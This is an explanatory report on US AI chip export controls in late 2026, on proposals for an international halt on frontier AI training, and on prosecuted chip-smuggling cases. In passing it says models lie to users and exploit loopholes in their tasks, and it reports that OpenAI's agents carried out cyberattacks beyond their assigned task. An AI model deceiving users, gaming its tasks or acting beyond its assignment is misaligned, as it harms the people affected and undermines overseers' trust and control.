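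According to Eastland, the version in the final defence negotiations would direct the Commerce Department to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. If the final text keeps the word "or", the department could accept inventory monitoring without location tracking. This matters for enforcing a pause because an inventory can depend on the owner's honesty, while a location check would give inspectors some independent evidence.

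Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November 2026, however, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track processors' locations for US government audits.

### Chipmaking machines, whistleblowers and American buyers

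The MATCH Act would restrict the machines that Chinese factories need to make advanced chips. This directly counters the argument about Huawei's protected market, because guaranteed customers are of limited use to a company that cannot get enough chips made. Under the version Eastland describes, US officials would first negotiate with allied governments. The administration would then have to apply American controls to foreign equipment makers, such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

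An earlier version would have banned these companies from servicing certain machines already in China, but negotiators softened it to require American permission instead. This is a significant concession because chipmaking machines need regular maintenance, and a ban would have hurt the factories that use them. ASML still expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people to report violations. Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced it in April 2025. BIS would give whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of any resulting fines and protect them from retaliation by employers. A tip from an employee who knows that a buyer's data centre is empty could help BIS more than requiring another form from the seller. The bill is not among the three that negotiators cleared for the defence bill in December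 2026.

Banks's GAIN AI Act would have required chip manufacturers to serve American customers before exporting advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in the defence bill it passed by 77 votes to 20 in October 2025, as Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reported. Nvidia then led a lobbying campaign against the measure, with White House support, and negotiators removed it from the final bill.

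Banks claims that the January 2026 rule on H200 sales adopted the core principles of the GAIN AI Act. The rule requires exporters to certify that American orders won't be delayed, but BIS can change it without asking Congress. At the December 2026 hearing, Banks asked Huang why he now wanted the highest-end chips to go to American companies after calling the Act "detrimental". Huang replied that he did not recall the comment and did not know the details of the bill.

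### The defence bill in December 2026

For much of 2026, the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act have been attached to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets military policy. The Senate's version included all three, but the House-passed version had no comparable provisions. In August, Semafor reported that the White House opposed the bills and that three conservative groups had sent House leaders a letter urging them to keep the bills. By November, the administration was suggesting changes to the bills but had not endorsed them.

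Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on 3 December, according to people who spoke to Eastland about the private negotiations. They said the three bills had changed very little. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it.

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, and a veto would risk military spending that Trump wants. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, predicts that Trump would have to sign the bill with almost anything in it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, puts the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at up to 65 per cent. Measures that have not passed when the current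 Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control.

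## The case for turning the controls into a halt on AI development

The bills in Congress would change how many American chips reach China, but not what American companies may train. People who want a halt think the training itself is dangerous, because a sufficiently capable model could cause a catastrophe whether its developer is in California or Hangzhou. They want governments to limit such training everywhere, since slowing developers in only one country would leave much of the risk in place. Export controls on chips are the closest existing tool for doing this.

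### Why a halt would begin with chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of this view in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that campaigns against building superintelligence. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

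Developers produce a model's behaviour through automated training rather than by writing its goals, and they can't inspect the trained model well enough to predict what it will do in a new situation. Models already lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite developers' efforts to prevent this. If a model far more capable than people had goals that conflicted with theirs, people might have no chance to correct the mistake.

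Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Nobody can check how well calibrated these opinions are, because they concern something that has never happened. But Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent risk would be far too high, because governments take strict precautions against much smaller risks from nuclear power.

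A country that stopped alone would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China stopped together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up.

Supporters of a halt would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They would therefore limit the amount of computing used in training, a cruder measure that inspectors can check in advance. Acting before training also matters because a dangerous model can do harm on far fewer chips than were needed to train it. Once such a model exists, governments would have to supervise how people run models as well as how they train them.

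Export controls could also support a halt without a treaty. Scher and Thiergart note that if strong chip controls and very good security for model weights preserved the American lead, the US government could limit frontier development through domestic regulation alone, at least for a while. The US would first deny chips to China, then impose limits at home. This works only while the lead lasts, and only if the US government is willing to slow down once it has secured that lead.

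### A slower pace or a halt

Many people in the AI industry want something weaker than a halt. In July 2026, employees of the leading companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warn that the companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing that progress. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

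The request is for the ability to slow down later, so people could sign even if they did not think the time to intervene had come, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). More than 1,200 people signed, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, but they disagree about the means. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea of pacing in statements to CNN, Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

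The statement does not mention chips. A signatory could support a worldwide chip register, voluntary rules among the companies, or neither. But anyone who wants to control the pace of all frontier AI development has to know who is training large models, which is hard without knowing who has the large computing clusters.

Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he gave two reasons: AI systems are increasingly helping to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task. He proposed three steps:

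1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law or other rules stand in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

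In November he added proposals for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

Amodei treats chip controls as a condition for slowing down safely. The Indian Express reports that he does not want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he backs restrictions on sending China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. According to The Decoder, he also called for tighter chip controls in an earlier essay. Under his plan, the evaluators would monitor the American companies, while export controls would stop Chinese companies from using the delay to get ahead. He therefore agrees with Senator Banks about selling chips to China and with Senator Warren about the need for limits at home.

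Scher and colleagues disagree with Amodei about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn a lot from the models they already have. Scher and colleagues think even five years might not be enough, and they plan for a halt lasting decades. They also doubt that early human-level AI could quickly do the safety research for people, because a weak system might fail at it and a more capable one might itself be unsafe. A year's delay could rest on trust among a few companies, but a halt of decades has to be designed to survive new governments, better chips and deliberate cheating.

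### The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues

The draft treaty would put the United States and China jointly in charge as the first members of an Executive Council, each with a veto over decisions. A technical body would run inspections and keep records. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses for negotiators to revise.

#### Limits on training

The treaty sorts training runs by the total number of arithmetic operations:

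- Below 10^22 operations, anyone may train without permission.
- From 10^22 to 10^24, the developer must first report the run and hand over its code and data for supervised review. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Above 10^24, training is banned.

A separate rule bans using more than 10^23 operations to further train a finished model, including one that predates the treaty. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Many have published weights, so governments can't stop people from running them, though they can prevent large improvements.

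The ban's limit of 10^24 operations is lower than the amount used to train some models that were freely available in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, for example, used about 3 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because better methods keep getting more out of the same computing. The technical body could exempt work such as self-driving cars and medical technology. Without an exemption, an American hospital would need a Chinese inspector's approval to train a model with 5 × 10^22 operations, even though that is well below the limit.

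The treaty bans training new large models, but a company could still run the models it had when the treaty took effect, such as chatbots, as long as inspectors could verify that its chips were doing only that.

#### Clusters of more than 16 H100s

The treaty would require any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored site. Under the export rules, 16 H100s have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 253,000. BIS's limit for Chinese tenants of foreign data centres is 12 million, about 47 times as high. In a year, a tenant just under that limit could perform more than nine times as many operations as the treaty would allow for a single training run.

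Scher and colleagues derived the cluster limit from the training limits. Using 8-bit arithmetic at half of full speed, an owner of 16 unmonitored H100s could reach the first threshold of 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach the second, 10^24. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

The memory test closes a gap in 3A090, which ignores the memory attached to a processor. Under a limit on arithmetic speed alone, someone could keep 106 of Nvidia's H20s outside the monitored sites. But each H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, and the memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, so 14 of them count as a covered cluster.

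Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if their owners network them to work on the same task. The last condition would catch a developer who joined small groups of chips over slow internet lines, if inspectors found out.

#### Gathering the chips

Governments would have 120 days to find every covered cluster, move it to a declared site if necessary, and give the technical body a register of the chips. The register would list their location, type, quantity, connections and, where available, serial numbers, and would be updated at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their existing owners. The owner of a small cluster might have to move the chips into a larger building and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now.

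Inspectors would monitor the sites continuously. They would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and check what operators say they are running. If inspectors could not tell whether a group of chips was being used for something forbidden, the operator would have to switch it off. Governments would treat broken chips as working ones until inspectors had certified their destruction, because someone might repair them.

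The 120-day deadline looks too optimistic, judging from the treaty's own appendix. Scher and colleagues expect to register clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more on the first day and clusters of 100 by about day 100, but clusters of 16 only in the second year. Until then, the unregistered clusters would still be a concern, since 100 H100s could reach the banned level in about four months. A government acting in good faith might therefore miss the deadline, and other governments would have to decide whether it was slow or dishonest.

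Scher and colleagues argue that old chips are worth finding even though factories will soon have made many more new ones, because the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. Supervising a hundred million newer chips does not help if 1,000 hidden H100s can carry out a banned run in less than two weeks.

They considered destroying the chips instead. A government that broke the treaty would then need perhaps a decade or more to rebuild its supply, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. They decided that the benefits of running existing AI were worth the shorter warning that came with keeping the chips, as long as governments had good inspections and were willing to act on what they found.

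#### Making and moving chips

Of the treaty's rules, those on production and trade most resemble export controls, and Scher and colleagues cite the American chip rules as a precedent. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory, through packaging and assembly, to installation at a declared site. They would also monitor the production of high-bandwidth memory. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the Executive Council could cap the world's annual production.

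The treaty borrows BIS's presumptions but changes who benefits from them:

| Sale | Treatment under the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| AI chips between members | Presumption of approval |
| Chipmaking equipment between members | Needs the agreement of the whole Executive Council |
| AI chips or chipmaking equipment to a non-member | Presumption of denial |
| Other chips at 28 nanometres or finer to a non-member | Only with authorisation and tracking |

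China would be a founding member of the treaty, so a sale of B200s from California to Shanghai would start with a presumption of approval. A sale to Japan would start with a presumption of denial if Japan had not joined. Supporters of denying chips to China would find this hard to accept, since they regard the chips as the source of China's military and economic gains. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead in AI under the treaty.

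The equipment rule is stricter because chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, while a factory can keep making them for much longer. Without the stricter rule, a government might join, build a chip industry with other members' machines and then leave. The last row in the table covers ordinary processors for phones and laptops, so a country has a strong commercial reason to join.

Every transfer of AI chips from the monitored clusters, even between two buildings in the same country, would need 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. US export rules have no comparable requirement for sales inside the United States.

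#### Restrictions on research

Chip limits alone would weaken every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, work that took 10^24 operations would take 10^22 after a little over four years, and anyone could then do it without permission. To keep pace, the technical body would have to cut the cluster limit from 16 H100s to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. A single invention can also cut the necessary computing sharply. One estimate credits the transformer, the design behind current language models, with reducing it by a factor of about seven.

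The treaty therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. This is probably its most controversial part, and Scher and colleagues say they do not like it either. It also goes far beyond export controls, since BIS's chip rules do not restrict research on training methods. But if the estimate is right, limits on chips without limits on research would delay AI development by a few years at most.

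Critics also fear that central control of chips and surveillance of researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept that the powers could be abused, but reply that a race to superintelligence might have a worse result, leaving ten people or fewer in control of it. Only readers who already expect superintelligence fairly soon will find this persuasive.

### The "Pause Button" and two proposals with higher ceilings

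In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a less detailed system, a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop any training run above a set amount of computing. They mention 10^25 operations as a possible first ceiling. One of them works for PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to stop the most powerful AI systems from being built.

Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that a pause needs three kinds of measures. Technical measures act on the chips, for example by capping the operations a chip may perform, fixing which other chips it can connect to at high speed, or making it stop unless an authority renews its licence. Traceability measures record where chips go and who uses them, through a global register, checks on customers and a documented chain of custody. Regulatory measures, in which they include export controls and production quotas,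 set the legal limits. They argue that the pause would probably collapse if any of the three were missing, which implies that export controls alone would probably not sustain it.

For each measure, they ask who sets the rule, who enforces it and who checks that it worked. They compare this to income tax, where a legislature sets the rates, employers withhold the tax from wages, and auditors later look for people who underpaid. Chip licensing resembles withholding because it acts before a violation, while seizing smuggled chips resembles collecting back taxes. The comparison fits US export controls fairly well, with the audit the weakest part. BIS has detailed rules and requires licences in advance, but after a sale it mostly depends on what sellers and buyers tell it.

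Al Ramiah and colleagues would also have an expert panel meet regularly and lower the ceiling whenever a model matched earlier models on a broad set of tests with less computing. This avoids a ban on research, but the panel would always be reacting to a model that somebody has already trained.

Two other proposals, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues (2025) and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), would allow much larger training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds of all four proposals. The last column below shows how many H100s a developer would need to reach each ban's threshold in a year, using 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of full speed.

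| Proposal | Approval or licence above | Ban above | H100s to reach the ban in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 operations | 10^24 operations | 80 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Not specified | 10^25 operations | 800 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 operations | 10^27 operations | 80,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^25 operations | 10^27 operations | 80,000 |

Miotti and Aguirre also limit the speed of a cluster. Miotti would require a licence for clusters equivalent to about 100 H100s or more and ban those above about 10,000. Aguirre's limits are ten times as high. At 40 per cent of full speed, the largest cluster Miotti allows would need about eight years to reach 10^27 operations, so his plan relies mainly on the speed limit. Aguirre's largest cluster would need nine or ten months, so his plan relies much more on counting the operations in each run.

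A higher ceiling is easier to enforce, because 80,000 H100s need a large building and a lot of electricity, while 80 fit in a shipping container. But it offers less protection, because a developer could stay just under 10^27 operations and still use about 300 times as much computing as DeepSeek-V3. If dangerous abilities appear below that level, the ban would not prevent them. Both proposals rely on the licence at 10^25 to catch such cases, which requires regulators who can tell a safe run from a dangerous one.

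Both also include switches to shut chips down and a register of chip locations. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals, only three include export controls on chips, and these two are not among them. Most designs for a pause start by supervising the people who already have chips.

### What the export rules already do

The table below compares what a pause needs with the US rules in force in December 2026. The second column covers rules that apply whether or not the chip's owner or user is American.

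| What a pause needs | Rules for everyone | Rules only for foreign buyers, users or sites | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define covered chips | 3A090 sets limits on speed and density | A limit on the total TPP that Chinese companies can rent abroad | A cluster limit for all users, and a test for memory attached to processors |
| Track production | Foundries presume that advanced logic chips are AI chips | Tighter rules for designers in countries that need licences | A count of every chip from factory to data centre, including Chinese factories |
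| Know owners and sites | None | Licence applications, and monthly reports on some American-owned sites | A register with serial numbers that includes the United States |
| Stop transfers | None | Licences for exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country | Control of sales inside the United States and of chips China makes itself |
| See use | None | Sellers' checks on a data centre's customers | Evidence of what the chips are computing |
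| Limit use | None | Bans on weapons and military uses, and the rental limit for Chinese companies | A ceiling on training runs |
| Shut down | None | BIS can refuse further exports and punish violations | A way to stop chips that are already installed |

The most reusable part of the controls is their definition of an AI chip. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent partly by its total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in the export rules, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could separate AI chips from other chips in the way the rules do. The rules for foundries could also provide a starting point for counting the chips produced, because foundries already have to ask what they are making and for whom.

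From the third row of the table down, the rules do not cover American companies operating in the United States. A government could fill some of these gaps by requiring paperwork, such as chip registration and sales reports, if it had the legal power. Monitoring and limiting how chips are used is harder, because it requires either on-site inspectors or chips that reliably report on themselves.

Some of the early steps would also suit supporters of denial. Scher and colleagues want governments to start tracking chips now, study smuggling routes, develop ways to verify a chip's location and keep advanced chipmaking in a small group of countries. The sponsors of the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act want much the same for different reasons. Scher and Thiergart point out that concentrating chips in fewer countries would also help a later treaty, because fewer governments would have to take part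 for inspections to work.

### Who may hold a chip, and what the holder may do

Export licensing restricts who may hold a chip, whereas a pause would restrict how any holder may use it. Suppose a Malaysian university wants to buy 32 H100s to run an existing model, while an American company in Texas plans to train a new model on 100,000. Under the export rules, the seller needs a licence to supply the university, but the company can buy and use its chips without one. Under the draft treaty, the university could run its model at a monitored site, but the company would have to cancel its training run.

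Export licences carry some conditions on use, but these concern the user's purpose. A Chinese company with a licence for 10,000 H200s must not use them for weapons or let companies on the Entity List rent them. It may still train a commercial model with more than 10^26 operations, a hundred times the level at which the treaty's ban begins.

The quantity rules also have different aims from a pause, which needs a limit that covers even the country with the most chips. The January 2026 rule's 50 per cent cap on exports to China preserves an American lead, but the cap rises with American sales, so it doesn't limit the total. The AI Diffusion Rule set ceilings only for the middle group of countries, and American companies could have bought any number of chips.

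## Whether the chips stay where the licence says

Limits on who may hold a chip work only if someone notices when it is passed to another holder. Since 2025, US prosecutors have brought several cases over Nvidia chips that went to China under paperwork that named buyers elsewhere. In November 2026 the Justice and Commerce departments counted 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Some defendants have pleaded guilty, but much of what follows is still allegation.

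### Super Micro's servers

The largest case concerns servers from Super Micro Computer, a Californian manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw; a manager in its Taiwan office, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang; and a broker, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that they had a company in South-East Asia order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claim that it would use them itself. Many of the servers allegedly went from the United States to Super Micro's site in Taiwan and then to the buyer, before a logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

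An intermediary bought $2.5 billion worth of servers over two years. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth reached China between late April and mid-May 2025, but they did not say in their announcement how much of the rest was diverted. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the intermediary was Thai and that the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

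The alleged concealment matters for any inspection system. When Super Micro audited the buyer's warehouse in August 2025, it found rows of what looked like its servers. Prosecutors say these were among thousands of non-working replicas, and that the real ones had already left for China. Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them to the replicas. Security cameras filmed them. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), one defendant also posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

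Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is a fugitive. Liaw's trial has been postponed and is now due in March 2027. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) attributes the postponement to a grand jury's demand for company documents.

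Super Micro is not a defendant. In March it said that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating, according to Associated Press' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). In August it announced that an inquiry led by its independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme. An internal inquiry in 2024 had examined 11 export transactions and found no sign of diversion. Gerut points out that, if the prosecutors are right, the scheme was already under way during that inquiry.

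### Smaller shipments through Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand

Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade, a computer company near Los Angeles, faces similar charges over more than $300 million worth of servers with A100 and H100 chips. Agents arrested him on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors allege that he told manufacturers the servers were for Malaysia and Singapore, to which exports did not then require a licence, and used freight forwarders to send them on.

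The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that Earthmade ordered 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million. A packing list showed them going to Kuala Lumpur, but soon afterwards an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. Nvidia called smuggling "a losing proposition" and said its work with law enforcement had led to prosecutions, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*.

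A Florida indictment from November 2025 charged Mathew Ho, Brian Raymond, Tony Li and Harry Chen over shipments of far fewer chips through Malaysia and Thailand. The Justice Department said that 400 A100s had reached China by January 2025, and that agents had stopped two later shipments, one of 50 H200s and one of ten supercomputers with H100s. Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* instead counts the H200s among the chips that arrived, and names the alleged front company as Janford Realtor. Corvex, a cloud start-up that Raymond claimed had hired him, denied employing him or having any connection with the scheme.

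Operation Gatekeeper, which prosecutors in Houston announced the following month, produced the first convictions among these cases. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, admitted smuggling H100s and H200s. The company had been inactive for a decade and used a vacant office with a fake address. From October 2024 it bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of chips from a supplier in North Carolina, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Hsu described the first batch as "Computer Servers" and sent it to Hong Kong through Singapore. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of his chips reached China.

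Prosecutors charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, over a separate stock of chips in New Jersey. An undercover agent watched workers there replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and agents seized equipment worth more than $30 million the next day. Gong allegedly hired the workers, and Yuan allegedly recruited people to inspect the mislabelled goods. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Yuan also discussed giving the authorities false information about the final customer.

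Singapore is also prosecuting a case, for fraud and money laundering rather than breaches of US export rules. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that in November 2026 it charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, over the purchase of 917 servers. His two companies allegedly bought them from a Singapore firm, Aperia International, in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. At eight chips per server, the servers would hold more than 7,000 chips, though the charges do not establish where they ended up.

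### Megaspeed

Investigators looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, have to determine whether it diverted chips or only rented them out. Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg figure relayed in HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. Its largest customer is reportedly Alibaba, which at the time could apparently rent those chips without a licence, provided that they stayed outside China. Investigators therefore have to establish whether the chips are still in the data centres.

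The Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents visited the company with Singapore police. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation but has not announced any charges. Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported its chips, although Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no evidence that they had left the country.

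Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On 12 November it said that it had hired an American law firm to count all its AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no diversion, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. That review deserves limited weight because Nvidia had profited from the sales it was reviewing. An independent count of serial numbers would be much better evidence.

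BIS put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, seventeen months after the site visit. It cited a risk of diversion, according to Business Standard's *Explained*, so the listing does not establish that any diversion took place. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argues that the listing will have almost no effect because BIS left out footnote 4, the designation that extends the list to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* argues that the omission matters mainly for weaker chips. The separate foreign direct product rule for advanced computing already covers Nvidia's best chips wherever TSMC makes them, and Megaspeed now faces a presumption of denial for those.

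### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

The most serious known failure involved a die made by TSMC, rather than smuggled Nvidia chips. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, but TechInsights later found the die in a Huawei processor. The order had apparently come through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. TSMC said that it complied with the law and had told the US government about the matter, and it stopped shipping to Sophgo.

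In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that TSMC had made more than 2 million such dies. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two, so they could supply about a million processors, each with roughly 80 per cent of an H100's arithmetic speed. That possible total is far larger than in any of the server cases, and the dies did not have to pass through a false buyer's warehouse. Huawei would still have needed memory and packaging for all the processors.

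### What companies have paid

Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might face a penalty of more than $1 billion. The largest corporate penalties for export violations so far have concerned other kinds of goods:

| Company | Penalty | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| ZTE, 2017 and 2018 | Up to $1.19 billion, then $1 billion more | Sales to Iran and North Korea, then false statements about disciplining staff |
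| Seagate, 2023 | $300 million | About $1.1 billion worth of hard drives for Huawei |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | About $252 million | Chipmaking machines for the Chinese foundry SMIC |
| Cadence, 2025 | About $140 million | Chip-design software for a Chinese military university |

Seagate said it had believed its sales were legal at the time. Cadence pleaded guilty to a criminal charge.

BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of a transaction. At the maximum fine, a seller making a 20 per cent profit on illegal exports would lose money on average if the chance of getting caught exceeded one in ten. Seagate's fine was only about 27 per cent of the sales, and at that rate the chance would have to exceed 70 per cent. Both figures leave out legal costs, lost business and prison for the people involved.

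The Commerce Department claimed in November 2026 that export penalties had risen eighteenfold since the Biden administration. Seagate's penalty under Biden was $300 million, and eighteen times that alone would be $5.4 billion, so the comparison presumably uses a narrower measure.

### How many chips in total

Court cases give a rough minimum for the number of chips diverted. Lui's 27 servers cost about $281,000 each, or $35,000 per chip if each server held eight. The table shows how many H100s the sums in the other allegations would buy at that price.

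| Hardware | Value | H100s at about $35,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu's chips that reached China | $50 million | 1,400 |
| Lui's alleged shipments | $300 million | 8,500 |
| Super Micro servers allegedly diverted in April and May 2025 | $510 million | 14,500 |
| Everything the Super Micro intermediary bought | $2.5 billion | 71,000 |

The first three rows add up to about 24,000 chips. If all the intermediary's servers went to China, the total rises to about 81,000. The Super Micro case also involves H200s and B200s, which cost more, so the real number of chips would be lower, but many would be faster.

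Wider estimates usually start from a 2025 study by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Nobody had counted the chips, so they relied on indirect evidence, including press reports of large deals. Their estimate supports the view that smuggling was substantial, but the top of the range is more than ten times the bottom, so policymakers cannot tell from it whether the controls let through a small or a large part of China's supply.

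Later in 2025, the Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people in the trade that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the US government restricted the H20 that April. It gave no upper estimate.

The most recent figures, from 2026, are based on Epoch AI's tally of chip owners, which Koopmanschap and Barten used. It leaves hundreds of thousands to millions of frontier AI chips without a known owner. Those chips were not necessarily smuggled. The method also doesn't catch every smuggled chip, because a tally based on sales would count the Super Micro servers as belonging to the company that ordered them.

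Court cases cannot establish how many chips are smuggled, because nobody knows what share investigators catch. If they catch half, 24,000 chips in court cases imply 48,000 smuggled, but if they catch 5 per cent, the total is 480,000. An increase in charges could mean more smuggling, more agents, or better tips. Cases can also come years after the smuggling starts, as when Lui was indicted in 2026 for shipments that began in 2023. The smugglers who get caught may also be the more careless ones, such as those who write to officials about where the servers went.

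Catching smugglers by several unconnected methods would help to estimate how many chips are missing. If customs checks and inventory audits kept finding the same missing chips, there would probably be few others to find, whereas finding different ones would mean the total was probably much larger. This comparison doesn't work yet, because investigators have found too few cases and their methods are too closely connected.

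### Who is liable after a resale

Nvidia sells some chips directly to their users, but many pass through server builders, a few large distributors and a much larger number of small resellers. BIS can impose a civil fine on a company that exports without a required licence, even if the company did not know it needed one. But Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are responsible for resold chips only if they have "knowledge" that the reseller means to divert them. Deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge, as it does in any other sale.

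Suppose a builder sells 100 servers to a distributor, which sells them to a Malaysian reseller, which sends them to Shenzhen. The reseller has broken US law even if it has never done business in the United States, because the controls apply to the goods wherever they go. The distributor is liable if it knew of the plan. The builder is probably not liable if the order looked ordinary and it made proper checks.

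The Super Micro case is harder because the person who allegedly deceived the compliance team was a senior executive and board member. Under US law, a company can be criminally liable for what an employee does as part of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if its compliance staff knew nothing.

The people most clearly liable are often the hardest to punish. BIS can fine a foreign reseller or cut it off from American goods, but an arrest abroad requires another government's help. A small trading company can also close before BIS fines it. This helps explain why the November 2026 rule makes sellers do so much of the checking.

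### Subsidiaries of listed companies

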